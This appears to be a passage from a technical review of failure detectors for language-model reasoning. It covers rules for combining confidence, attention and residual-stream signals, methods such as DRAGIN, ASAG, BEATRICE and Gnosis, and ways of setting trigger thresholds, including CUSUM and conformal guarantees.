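Output confidence misses confident mistakes, attention weights don't show how the model uses the tokens it attends to, and a probe may detect that a problem is hard rather than that the attempt is failing. If these weaknesses affect different traces, a trigger that combines signals should catch more failures or raise fewer false alarms. Otherwise, a second signal adds computation with little benefit.

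### Rules for combining two detectors

The simplest rules work on yes-or-no decisions. An AND gate fires only if both detectors fire, and an OR gate fires if at least one does. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and fails on 200 of them, and two detectors each flag 70% of the failures and 10% of the correct answers. What a gate achieves then depends on how far the two sets of flags overlap:

| Rule | Overlap | Failures flagged, of 200 | Correct answers flagged, of 800 | Recall | Precision |
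|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | – | 140 | 80 | 70% | 64% |
| AND | Independent | 98 | 8 | 49% | 92% |
| AND | Halfway to identical | 119 | 44 | 59.5% | 73% |
| OR | Independent | 182 | 152 | 91% | 54% |
| OR | Halfway to identical | 161 | 116 | 80.5% | 58% |
| Either gate | Identical | 140 | 80 | 70% | 64% |

If the detectors always err together, combining them with either gate doesn't help. The AND gate is especially sensitive to shared false alarms, which rise from 8 to 44 in the halfway case.

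"Independent" here means independent among the failures and, separately, among the correct answers. Two useful detectors will always correlate to some extent across all traces because both track failure, so that correlation doesn't show whether their errors coincide.

A developer could also reduce false alarms by making one detector's threshold stricter, so the fairest comparison between rules uses the same false-positive rate. Suppose each detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for failures and for correct answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one detector would catch about 30% of failures, compared with 49% for the AND gate with independent errors. At 19%, one detector would catch about 82%, compared with 91% for the OR gate with independent errors. Under this assumption, combining detectors with independent errors catches more failures than adjusting one detector's threshold.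 UPAIR's stagnant diagnosis is an AND gate of this kind, and its second condition made the flags more precise.

Other rules combine the scores before applying a single threshold. Multiplying them works like a soft AND because one low score keeps the product low. Warning scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.18, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Early fusion joins all the features, such as a residual vector, an entropy and several attention masses, into one input and trains one classifier on it. The classifier can learn that high entropy matters only when attention is diffuse, but thousands of residual-stream numbers may outweigh a single entropy value. Late fusion trains a detector for each signal and then combines their scores. This keeps the weaker signals from being outweighed but loses any interaction between signals at individual tokens.

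Gates and products need no training, although each gate adds a threshold to choose. Fusion usually learns its weights from labelled traces.

### DRAGIN: entropy times attention

DRAGIN, a retrieval system that Weihang Su and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example of multiplying the signals together. Like FLARE, it decides during generation whether to look something up. It multiplies each token's entropy by the largest attention weight the token receives from any later token, and it ignores common function words. If a score exceeds the threshold, DRAGIN searches for documents and the model continues from that point.

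The product reflects the idea that uncertainty matters only where later text depends on it. A token with an entropy of 1.14 nats scores 0.57 if its largest attention weight from any later token is 0.5, but only 0.06 if that weight is 0.05. This helps with the problem that many uncertain tokens are connectives with little bearing on the answer. The score is available only after a short delay because it depends on later tokens.

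Liu and colleagues ran DRAGIN as a baseline on six sets of factual questions. With Qwen3.5-9B, an average of 35.0% of DRAGIN's answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 37.0% when the system retrieved once for every question. With a small Gemma 4 model, the figures were 21.8% and 26.1%. DRAGIN did better than single retrieval on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several facts (29.8% against 26.0% with Qwen). Answers of a few words may give a token-level trigger too little text to work with, so these results are weaker evidence about long reasoning.

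### ASAG: attention as a check on confidence

Because DEER relies on confidence alone, it can cut off a trace that is confidently wrong. ASAG, a system from Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help*, adds a condition on attention. At each "Wait", it prompts the model for an answer and averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It also computes the attention entropy of the prompt's tokens and an equal number of recent reasoning tokens, over all heads in the last four layers. The comparison is with the entropy *H*<sub>1</sub> at the first "Wait":

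$$\Delta H = \frac{H - H_1}{H_1}$$

| | Entropy down by more than 10% | Entropy not down by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.95 | Stop and answer | Continue, after a check for circling |
| Confidence below 0.95 | Continue, with a nudge towards the trial answer | Continue, after a check for circling |

At the first "Wait" there is no earlier entropy to compare with, so the decision depends on confidence alone. The nudge mixes the trial answer's probabilities into the next-token distribution with a weight of 5%. To check for circling, ASAG compares the average attention per token on the previous stretch of reasoning with that on the current stretch. If the previous stretch gets more attention, ASAG inserts a message telling the model that its reasoning is wrong and that it should try a different approach. After a set number of these messages, ASAG stops the reasoning.

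The 10% threshold comes from a pilot study with Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems. For each of the 274 problems that the model eventually solved, Li and colleagues found the point where its trial answer first became correct. In more than 70% of those traces, attention entropy was over 10% lower at that point than a fifth of the way to it. At the intermediate points, only a minority of traces showed a drop that large.

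Text length could produce some of this drop. ASAG divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens available, so a head that always spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens would score 0.67 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.56 in one of 4,000, a fall of 17% with no change in focus. The pilot suggests that length is not the main cause, because the reasoning also quadrupled in length between the 20% and 80% marks, yet entropy usually fell by less than 10%. More importantly, the pilot covered only solved problems. A model that settles on a wrong answer might concentrate its attention in the same way, and the second condition would then not prevent the stop.

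Average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks was as follows:

| Model | No intervention | DEER | ASAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.0% | 71.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.8% | 77.2% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 60.5% | 62.3% |

Both methods used between 63% and 69% of the usual number of tokens. ASAG's advantage over DEER is 1.2 to 2.6 points, and some of it comes from very few problems. With Qwen3-4B, ASAG solved three more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, which accounts for 2.0 of the 2.6 points.

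The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the attention condition from that of ASAG's other actions. The nudge mainly saves tokens, since removing it changed average accuracy by at most half a point. But the message about circling improved accuracy, and DEER has no equivalent, so the gain from the AND gate alone is unknown. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, every early stop gave a correct answer, although the model got only 66.7% of the problems right overall, which is some evidence that the gate stops at good moments. But the same figure for DEER is missing, and confidence alone might have done nearly as well.

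Li and colleagues also measured the correlation between confidence and the change in entropy. It was −0.71 on AMC 2023, an easier competition, and −0.38 on AIME 2024. Attention therefore overlaps less with confidence on hard problems, where DEER most needs a second signal. These correlations pool right and wrong trial answers, so they don't show whether the two signals are wrong on the same answers.

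### Latent Phase-Shift Rollback: direction and entropy

In *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (LPSR), Gupta and Kumar combine the residual stream with output entropy to detect errors. At every token, LPSR checks one layer for an abrupt reversal in the direction of the residual vector, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. STARS uses a similar movement signal, and most of its spikes were ordinary transitions, so there is good reason for LPSR to add entropy as a second condition. When LPSR detects an error, it discards the most recent tokens, restores the model's stored state from before them and adds a precomputed steering vector.

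LPSR raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 28.8% to 44.0%, using about three times the usual number of tokens. Asking the model to correct itself lowered accuracy to 19.8%, and choosing the best of 16 samples gave 36.2% while using over five times as many tokens as LPSR. However, the 28.8% baseline is low compared with the MAGS experiments, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.8% on the same benchmark with no intervention. Some of LPSR's gain may therefore come from compensating for an unusually weak setup.

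Gupta and Kumar repeated the experiment at 32 layers. Errors were easiest to detect at layer 14, with an AUROC of 0.718, but accuracy there was only 29.2%, compared with 44.0% at layer 16. Choosing the layer by detection alone would have lost almost all the benefit. The large difference between nearby layers is also a reason for caution, because 44.0% is the best of 32 attempts if the sweep used the test problems.

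### BEATRICE: four kinds of signal from one model

ASAG and LPSR each pair two signals and change several other things at once, so their results show little about what each signal contributes. Liu and colleagues tested this more systematically with a detector called BEATRICE. It uses the residual vectors, output probabilities and attention weights that they recorded from Qwen3.5-9B, along with a fourth family of signals. This family consists of the size of the vector that each attention and feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, and how much that vector raises the score of the emitted token.

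Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of the 15 non-empty subsets of the four feature families. Each network joins its features at every token (early fusion), processes the question, the answer and any retrieved passage separately, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. They then selected networks one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved AUROC on validation questions, and stopped when the best addition improved it by less than 0.0005. A final network combines the selected ones (late fusion).

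The training data were 30,000 questions that require several facts. Tests used new questions of the same kind and three sets of simpler questions that played no part in training: PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The model answered from memory or with a passage, and the prompt told it to give no reasoning. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers was:

| Detector | Memory, familiar type | Memory, Natural Questions | Passage, familiar type | Passage, Natural Questions |
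|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual vector only | 0.834 | 0.795 | 0.929 | 0.880 |
| Other three families | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| All four in one network | 0.839 | 0.813 | 0.927 | 0.877 |
| One network per family, combined | 0.837 | 0.785 | 0.929 | 0.878 |
| BEATRICE | 0.839 | 0.814 | 0.932 | 0.896 |
| Text only, fine-tuned classifier | 0.831 | 0.771 | 0.900 | 0.620 |

The residual vector is the best single signal by a wide margin. With or without a passage, the best single network on the validation questions used three of the four signal families, and adding the fourth did not help. BEATRICE combines three networks, all of which use the residual vector. In the version for answers from memory, the three networks together cover all four families.

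On the same questions, BEATRICE beat the residual vector alone by 0.016 to 0.021 on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA with a passage. The gain was 0.010 on TriviaQA from memory. On PopQA it was 0.006 to 0.007, which was not statistically significant, and it was no larger on the familiar question type. The extra signals therefore help a little, mostly on unfamiliar questions. Some of this gain may come from using three networks instead of one, since combining networks often improves predictions even when they all read the same input. An ensemble of three residual-vector networks would have been a better control.

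Liu and colleagues also report that the weaker signals correctly classify a third to a half of the answers that the residual-vector detector gets wrong. Random guessing would do as well. They set each detector to flag as many answers as are actually wrong, so its mistakes are half missed failures and half false alarms. A detector that flagged 70% of answers at random would catch 70% of the residual-vector detector's missed failures and clear 30% of its false alarms, correcting half of its mistakes. The result suggests that the detectors tend to err on the same answers, which fits the small gains from fusion.

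The text-only classifier, which has no access to the model's internals, came within 0.008 AUROC of BEATRICE on familiar questions answered from memory. Its AUROC fell much further on Natural Questions with a passage, to 0.620, although simpler text classifiers reached up to 0.833 there.

Liu and colleagues tested when each family of signals matters by replacing its inputs with their averages and counting how often a network's verdict changed. Replacing the output probabilities changed few verdicts. In the changed cases, the original verdict had been right 75% of the time for answers from memory and 58% for answers with a passage. For attention, the figures were 57% from memory and 81% with a passage. Attention responds mainly to whether the answer appears word for word in the passage, a weakness it shares with the lookback ratio. When a wrong answer did appear in the passage, attention pushed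 the verdict in the right direction in 11% of cases on familiar questions and in none on Natural Questions or TriviaQA.

BEATRICE had a higher AUROC than all 23 other detectors on almost every test. The main exception was TriviaQA answered from memory, where a method that samples ten extra answers reached 0.921 and BEATRICE reached 0.874. On Gemma 4, BEATRICE led in five of eight tests. Attention was a stronger signal on that model, and Lookback Lens beat BEATRICE by 0.948 to 0.935 on familiar questions with a passage. The best mix of signals evidently depends on the model.

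### BEATRICE as a retrieval trigger

Liu and colleagues' retrieval system, PGIR, uses two versions of the detector. One version scores the answer the model gives from memory. If the score is below the threshold of 0.6, PGIR retrieves three passages, the model answers again, and the other version, trained on answers written with passages, scores the new draft. For each further search, PGIR adds the latest answer to the query and skips passages it has already used. If no draft has passed by the last round, PGIR returns the one with the highest score.

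In one example, the model had to identify the gemstone called the Moonstone in Wilkie Collins's novel. It answered "Moonstone", which scored 0.57, so PGIR retrieved. The next answer, "Diamond", was correct and scored 0.90. In another example, the model had to name the vegetable whose varieties include Arctic King and Tom Thumb. The correct answer was lettuce, but the model answered "Onions" (0.26) and then "Cauliflower" (0.01), so PGIR could only return a low-scoring wrong answer.

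Over the six question sets, 40.8% of PGIR's answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 37.0% for retrieving once for every question and 37.7% for Probing-RAG, the best competing trigger. PGIR generated 3.56 answers per question on average. With Gemma 4, the exact-match rates were 31.9% for PGIR, 26.1% for retrieving once and 30.4% for Probing-RAG.

PGIR's gain plausibly comes from scoring the answer after retrieval as well as before, which lets the system reject a bad draft and search again. But PGIR can also read up to twelve passages, while single retrieval reads three, and Liu and colleagues did not test a version that always retrieves four times and keeps the best-scoring draft. They also did not test PGIR with the residual-vector detector alone. The fused and residual-vector detectors differ by at most about 0.02 in AUROC, so fusion probably explains little of the improvement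 in answers.

### Gnosis: whole traces instead of single vectors

BEATRICE's answers are a few words long, but Gnosis, the detector in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025), scores full solutions, which can run to thousands of tokens. It compresses the final-layer residual vectors for the whole sequence to a fixed number of vectors, such as 192, and shrinks each head's attention map, the grid of weights from every token to every earlier one, to a fixed size, such as 256 by 256. Small networks summarise the two sets of inputs, and a final step combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is correct. Because the sizes are fixed, scoring took 25 milliseconds whether the limit on the solution was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens.

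Gnosis uses the final-layer vectors from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. This gives it indirect access to much of the information in entropy and other confidence scores, although it does not use any of these scores as a separate input.

| AUROC, Qwen3-1.7B | Competition mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Small neural probe on hidden states | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
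| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Gnosis improves on the probe by 0.09 to 0.16, far more than fusion added in BEATRICE. But Gnosis also reads the whole sequence of vectors and uses a larger network, and either difference, rather than attention, could explain the gain. The gain is larger on TriviaQA, which has short factual answers, than on mathematics, so these figures are not evidence that attention is especially useful in long reasoning.

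Another result suggests that Gnosis does not depend on the answering model's own computation. Ghasemabadi and Niu used a version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge solutions by a 4-billion-parameter one. The two models' vectors differ in length, so the small model presumably had to read the larger one's text. On mathematics, this version scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for one trained on the larger model. Most of the useful signal therefore seems to be available to any similar model that reads the solution, which would make it closer to a verifier's judgement than to information about an error that only the answering model has. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an external judge, did better than Gnosis on mathematics solutions by gpt-oss-20B, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.85.

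### When a second signal adds little

Low correlation between two signals does not guarantee a useful combination. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This routing is separate from attention, but it also reflects the model's computation. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose among 64 solutions to the same problem. The paper's method, RAD, compares which experts each solution used over the 16 tokens where its final answer begins, and picks the solution most similar to its ten nearest neighbours. The effect is similar to taking a majority vote, but RAD does this without reading the answers.

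Chen and colleagues add confidence to RAD by first discarding the less confident half of the solutions. Over ten model configurations and five mathematics and science sets, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 74.2%, or about ten more correct answers out of 3,180. It rose by 1.5 points for Qwen3-Next-80B and 0.4 for gpt-oss-20B, and fell by 0.1 to 0.2 for the other two model families. Simple majority voting scored 73.6%, and neither version of RAD was significantly better.

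Adding confidence to RAD probably gained little because the two signals are useful on different problems, while a fixed rule applies both to all of them. In a controlled experiment, when fewer than about 40% of the solutions were correct, RAD did worse than a random choice because it tended to follow the wrong majority, while confidence did better than chance. Overlap doesn't explain the small gain, since the correlation between the two scores was only about 0.03. Confidence also contributed more when the routing signal was weaker. When RAD read only the marker that opens the answer, adding confidence raised accuracy from 71.1% to 72.8%.

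*VisConf* (Usman, Ayub and colleagues, 2026) examines whether confidence and attention to the image should be high at the same token when a model answers questions about images. Each solution is scored by its confidence and the share of its attention that goes to the image. One method multiplies the two signals at every token and averages the products. Another averages each signal over the whole solution and multiplies the averages. If the attention shares at two tokens are 0.8 and 0.2 and the confidence scores are 0.2 and 0.8, the first method gives 0.16 and the second gives 0.25.

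Usman and colleagues ranked solutions by each score and compared accuracy in the top and bottom quarters. The gap was 3.5 points for confidence, 4.8 for image attention, 5.4 for the token-level product and 6.0 for the product of averages. The token-level product therefore did slightly better than either signal alone, but matching the signals token by token was no advantage. When the researchers paired confidence and attention values at random within each solution, the resulting score detected correct solutions as well as the product of averages did. This gives reason to question DRAGIN's premise that uncertainty and attention matter most where they coincide, although DRAGIN uses a different attention measure and looks for single tokens.

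In the same data, accuracy was 49.5% for solutions with both high image attention and high confidence, 48.3% when only image attention was high, 47.9% when only confidence was high, and 43.4% when both were low. The largest drop occurs when both are low, which suggests that a failure trigger should fire in that case. Its precision would still be poor, since about 57% of the flagged solutions would be wrong, compared with about 52% of all solutions in the set.

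### Labels and timing

All seven systems are gold-free at run time, but most used labels somewhere in their preparation:

| System | When it reads the signals | Labels in setting the threshold or rule | Labels in training the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN | As the model writes | Only if the developer tunes it on solved questions | None |
| ASAG | At each "Wait" | Yes, from traces with known answers | None |
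| LPSR | At every token | Yes, if the developer picks the layer by accuracy | None |
| BEATRICE and PGIR | After each short answer | Yes | Yes |
| Gnosis | After the solution, or partway through | Usually | Yes |
| RAD with confidence | After 64 solutions | No threshold, but results guided the choice of tokens to read | None |
| VisConf | After 8 to 32 solutions | No threshold | None |

None of these systems uses a correctness probe, attention weights and output confidence together to trigger an intervention during reasoning. BEATRICE uses all three, but it scores finished answers from a model prompted not to reason. ASAG and LPSR act during reasoning, but each omits one of the three signals. Gnosis can score unfinished solutions, according to Ghasemabadi and Niu, but it has no separate confidence input.

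BEATRICE's results may not carry over to triggering in the middle of a trace, where there is no final answer to read. When Liu and colleagues removed the features from one span of text at a time and retrained the detector, removing the answer's features usually lowered AUROC the most, by up to 0.032. A trigger could prompt the model for a trial answer, as ASAG does, but nobody has shown that the residual vector would still be the strongest signal mid-trace, or that the other signals would add as much.

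## Setting the threshold, and what happens on unfamiliar inputs

A threshold turns a detector's score into a decision. Methods for choosing the threshold differ in whether they need gold labels and what they assume about future inputs.

| Threshold | Gold labels to set it | What it assumes about future inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | None | The value means the same for every model and task |
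| Quantile of unlabelled scores | None | Scores keep their distribution, and failures stay about as common |
| Relative to the same trace | None | Traces start out sound, so a failure stands out |
| Tuned on labelled data | Yes | Failures and successes keep their separate score distributions |
| Conformal guarantee | Yes | New cases come from the same source as the labelled ones |

A fixed threshold is the simplest choice, but the error rate it gives depends on the signal. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared several signals for stopping a trace early and found that the threshold for a given error rate varied widely between them.

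GUARD and UPAIR avoid this problem by comparing a trace with its own earlier steps. But a trace that goes wrong at the start sets a bad baseline, and most errors in the GUARD study began in the first 30% of the trace. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead compares each 64-token window with reference windows from the same position in other traces, which corrects for scores that drift as a trace grows.

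With labelled data, a common choice is the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. In the detection example from the first section, J is 62.5 points at the strict threshold and 50 at the loose one, so the developer would choose the strict one. J doesn't depend on how common failures are, so the developer would make the same choice on the easier problems, where 12 of the 15 flags were false. Goel and colleagues used Youden's threshold, a looser one at 0.7 times its value, and one at the 99th percentile of scores on clean traces. Intervening at the looser threshold repaired more answers but also broke more.

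Tuning the threshold for final accuracy takes more computation. A developer can use saved scores to calculate how often a new threshold would have triggered an intervention, but not whether the final answers would have been correct, because an intervention changes the rest of the trace. Kim and colleagues therefore generated new traces for every setting they tried.

### Quantile thresholds

Suppose a developer puts the threshold at the 90th percentile of warning scores. The trigger will then fire on about 100 of the next 1,000 attempts, as long as the scores keep the same distribution. How many of those 100 are failures is another matter, even for a perfect detector that ranks every failure above every success:

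| Failures in 1,000 attempts | Attempts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 100% | 25% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100 | 20% | 100% |

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate confidence threshold for each problem. Its system, DeepConf, has the model write 16 complete solutions and records the confidence of the least confident 2,048-token window in each. In the stricter setting, the threshold is the 90th percentile of those 16 values. DeepConf stops any further solution whose confidence drops below the threshold, then chooses the answer by a vote among the remaining solutions. This requires no answer key, but it discards about nine in ten solutions whether the problem is easy or hard.

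On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, 78.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's solutions were right. If a filter keeps only 10 of every 100 solutions, at least 69 of the 90 it discards are right, so at least three-quarters of its flags are false. This does little harm in a vote, which needs only a few good solutions, but a system that rewrote every flagged solution would risk spoiling many right answers. Even in a vote, the same quantile can help one model and hurt another. When Fu and colleagues kept the tenth of solutions with the most confident endings, accuracy on HMMT rose from 69.6% to 83.9% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% for GPT-OSS-120B.

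### When the scores shift

A threshold can fail on new inputs even if the detector still ranks them correctly. Suppose correct answers score about 0.3, failures score about 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. If a new style of question adds 0.3 to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but the trigger fires on every answer.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) measured such a shift with a probe for memorised text. The threshold was the 90th percentile on general text, so the probe should have fired at 10% of positions. It did on new text from the same source, but it fired at 3.8% of positions on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions.

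*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that thresholds did not carry over between datasets. Its probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

The ranking can also get worse, as it did for BEATRICE on Natural Questions. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell right from wrong answers to medical exam questions, then varied the questions' writing style, specialty and source separately to find out which changes matter. Averaged over four models, AUROC fell by about 0.03 on new specialties, 0.10 on new writing styles, and 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam collections.

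The comparison slightly favours writing style, because Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer for each style on its own test set but kept the original layer for the other collections. They also report that a threshold tuned on one style did not transfer even where AUROC did. The probes judged answers supplied by the researchers, so the results may not carry over exactly to a model's own errors.

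### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A trigger that reads a noisy score at every step has many chances to fire by mistake. Kim and colleagues' running sum, *S<sub>t</sub>* = max(0, *S<sub>t−1</sub>* + *b<sub>t</sub>* − *k*), reduces this risk because the trigger fires only when the sum exceeds *h*. The rule is known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The slack *k* is the score that counts as neutral. Higher scores raise the sum and lower ones reduce it. Because the sum can't go below zero, a long run of low scores does not build up credit that would delay a later alarm. With *k* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.6, two of the settings that Kim and colleagues used, five steps might go like this:

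| Step | Score *b* | Previous sum + *b* − 0.4 | New sum | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |

A plain threshold of 0.75 would have fired at step 1. With these settings, one spike can't trigger CUSUM when its sum is zero, because even a score of 1 adds only 0.6. But Kim and colleagues used *k* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.45 for their signal based on output probabilities, and with those settings a single score above 0.75 is enough to trigger it.

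Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory of CUSUM to text that starts to make unsupported claims. A standard choice for *k* is halfway between the average score on sound text and the average score on faulty text. A higher *h* makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. If γ is the average number of sound tokens between false alarms, the shortest possible average delay is approximately

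$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where *D* measures how much evidence each faulty token provides. Itkin estimated *D* at 3.5 nats, which gives 1.3 tokens for γ = 100. That estimate relies on a bell-curve model that Itkin elsewhere describes as wrong for these features, so the exact figure is doubtful.

Real detectors were far slower. The best took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the faulty passages they caught, and every detector caught fewer than a third of faulty passages at the onset. These results came with one false alarm per 100 tokens, which is more than one per sound answer on average, since answers were about 120 tokens long. Most of the best detector's advantage over a simple linear one came from scoring each token better, and only about a quarter came from accumulating scores across tokens.

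Accumulating a poor signal doesn't make it reliable. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), a monitor that accumulated token log-probabilities raised an alarm on 63% of healthy artificial token streams but only 42% of those stuck in a confident loop.

### CUSUM for bias correction

Kim and colleagues' main test of timing used GPT-4o-mini, a hosted model whose internals they could not read, so a judge model scored each reasoning step for reliance on stereotypes. They compared the CUSUM trigger with no intervention and with interventions on a fixed schedule. On 252 questions where the text settled the answer, the results were:

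| Condition | Accuracy | Interventions per question |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 92.1% | 0 |
| Fixed schedule | 82.9% | 1.00 |
| CUSUM trigger | 90.1% | 0.60 |

The trigger clearly beat the schedule, but its 2-point difference from no intervention was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). On 252 ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "not enough information", both triggered and scheduled interventions raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.2%, but the trigger's gain disappeared when a different model acted as judge.

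The trigger's advantage over the schedule may not be due to timing alone. The schedule inserted a general request to check for unsupported assumptions, while the trigger inserted a message about the suspected stereotype. Kim and colleagues did not test either message with the other timing. The advantage also depended on the model. On questions where the text settled the answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 67.0% with the schedule and 64.7% with the trigger.

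Oddly, the trigger in the GPT-4o-mini test intervened 0.60 times per question where the text settled the answer, but only 0.06 times per ambiguous question. Error rates without intervention were similar, at 7.9% and 6.0% respectively, so they do not explain the tenfold difference.

In the separate test on six open models described in the first section, triggering on output probabilities raised accuracy on ambiguous questions by 1.3 to 9.9 points. On questions that the text did answer, triggering this way lowered accuracy in five models by 1.9 to 15.6 points. The interventions made 3,112 right answers to those questions wrong and corrected 761 wrong ones. In one trace, the model correctly cited a statement that a son had been caught drinking and driving. The son was also the stereotyped answer, so the step scored 1.00, and the intervention changed the right answer to "not enough information".

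Tuning did not help, because the selected settings (*k* = 0.45, *h* = 0.30) produced the same traces on new questions as the defaults, possibly in part because a single score above 0.75 can fire the trigger under either. Computing the signal also requires knowing which answer is stereotyped. The benchmark specifies this, but an ordinary user's question would not.

### A gate that missed every case

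In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) tested a trigger on inputs unlike those used to set its threshold, and fixed the success criteria before collecting the data. The model was a 25.7-million-parameter transformer trained on artificial problems about cause and effect. Each problem describes a small system of variables, called a world, and asks what would happen if someone changed one of them. In confounded worlds, a hidden factor distorts the correlation between two variables, and the model tends to follow the correlation even though a probe can read the causal structure from its residual stream.

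Xun's trigger was meant to recognise these worlds and steer the model towards the causal answer. A linear probe read the residual stream at the tokens describing the evidence, and Xun set its threshold on 40 calibration worlds. In the validation part of that set, the probe never fired on ordinary worlds and caught half of those that needed help. (The paper's abstract describes the calibration result differently.)

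On new worlds, the outcome was almost the reverse:

| Inputs | Generations | Trigger fired |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worlds, three training runs of the probe | 640 per run | 44, 44 and 47 times (6.9–7.3%) |
| Confounded worlds | 2,400 | 0 times |

The limit for ordinary worlds was 2%. A trigger that fired at random 7% of the time would have acted on about 168 of the 2,400 confounded cases. Xun concludes that the probe had learned what unusual calibration worlds looked like rather than which worlds required intervention.

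The calibration result was weak evidence. Only nine of the 40 worlds needed help, and the validation set probably included about two of them among its eight worlds. If each of the six or so ordinary worlds is one independent test, a trigger with a true false-alarm rate of 7% would raise no false alarms on them about 65% of the time. Probes could also fail on unfamiliar worlds. When Xun earlier tested a more complex probe on families of worlds left out of its training, the probe's worst AUROC was 0.37, which is below chance.

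Xun first recorded that the intervention disturbed the model without helping it. But the logs for individual generations showed that no intervention had occurred on confounded worlds.

Xun then removed the gate and steered the model on every input. Xun measured success by fitting a line to the model's responses against the true causal effects; an ideal model would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The intercept fell from 0.382 without steering to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, still far above the target of 0.08. The slope also fell, from 0.82 to 0.57, so the responses tracked the true effects less closely. Computing a separate direction for each input did no better than using a fixed one. Even a perfect gate would therefore not have reached the target with this intervention.

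Xun argues that no linear direction at this point in the model would suffice, but testing two strengths and a few ways of computing the direction is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The model is tiny by current standards and the task is artificial, so the percentages are also weak evidence about large language models. The same failure may still occur in other settings, with a trigger passing calibration but then not firing on the cases it was built for.

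### Conformal guarantees for part of a trace

Conformal methods use labelled cases to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on errors. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, apply this to the opening part of a finished trace, so that a system can keep the sound steps and redo the rest. Their method, CROP, works as follows:

1. A detector gives every step a risk score. It can be a probe, an output-probability score or a separate verifier.
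2. For a threshold λ, CROP keeps all steps before the first one that scores above λ.
3. On *n* calibration traces with an error label for every step, it counts the traces whose kept part contains an error. Call this number *e*(λ).
4. It chooses the largest λ for which

$$\frac{1 + e(\lambda)}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the acceptable risk. With 199 calibration traces and α = 5%, up to nine kept parts may contain an error. With fewer than 19 traces, no threshold qualifies and CROP keeps nothing.

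The kept part of a new trace contains a labelled error with probability at most α. This guarantee holds even if the detector is poor, although then only a short opening of each trace is kept. It depends on exchangeability, which means that the new trace is statistically interchangeable with the calibration traces. This is reasonable if they share the same kind of problem, model, prompt and labelling procedure. A change in any of these can break the guarantee.

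The probability is also an average over all traces, including those with no errors. In one set of logic problems that Cheung and colleagues set aside, only 1.8% of traces contained an error. CROP kept every step and still met its 5% target, with a measured risk of 1.7%. In their other tests, risk tended to be higher than average for the longest traces and hardest problems.

The best risk scores came from a separate model trained to judge mathematical steps. When Cheung and colleagues had another model continue from the kept steps, its accuracy was 1.0 to 5.5 points higher than the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, and about 1 point lower in the other three. But among wrong traces where CROP kept a labelled error, repair accuracy was 20 points lower than when the model saw only the question.

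*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests such guarantees on new tasks, using models that control robots. One conformal method met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on new ones. A different procedure, Learn-then-Test, met its targets in far more runs on the new tasks. It also returns no threshold when the calibration data can't support the target, so a developer knows that there is no guarantee.

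### Logging when a trigger fires

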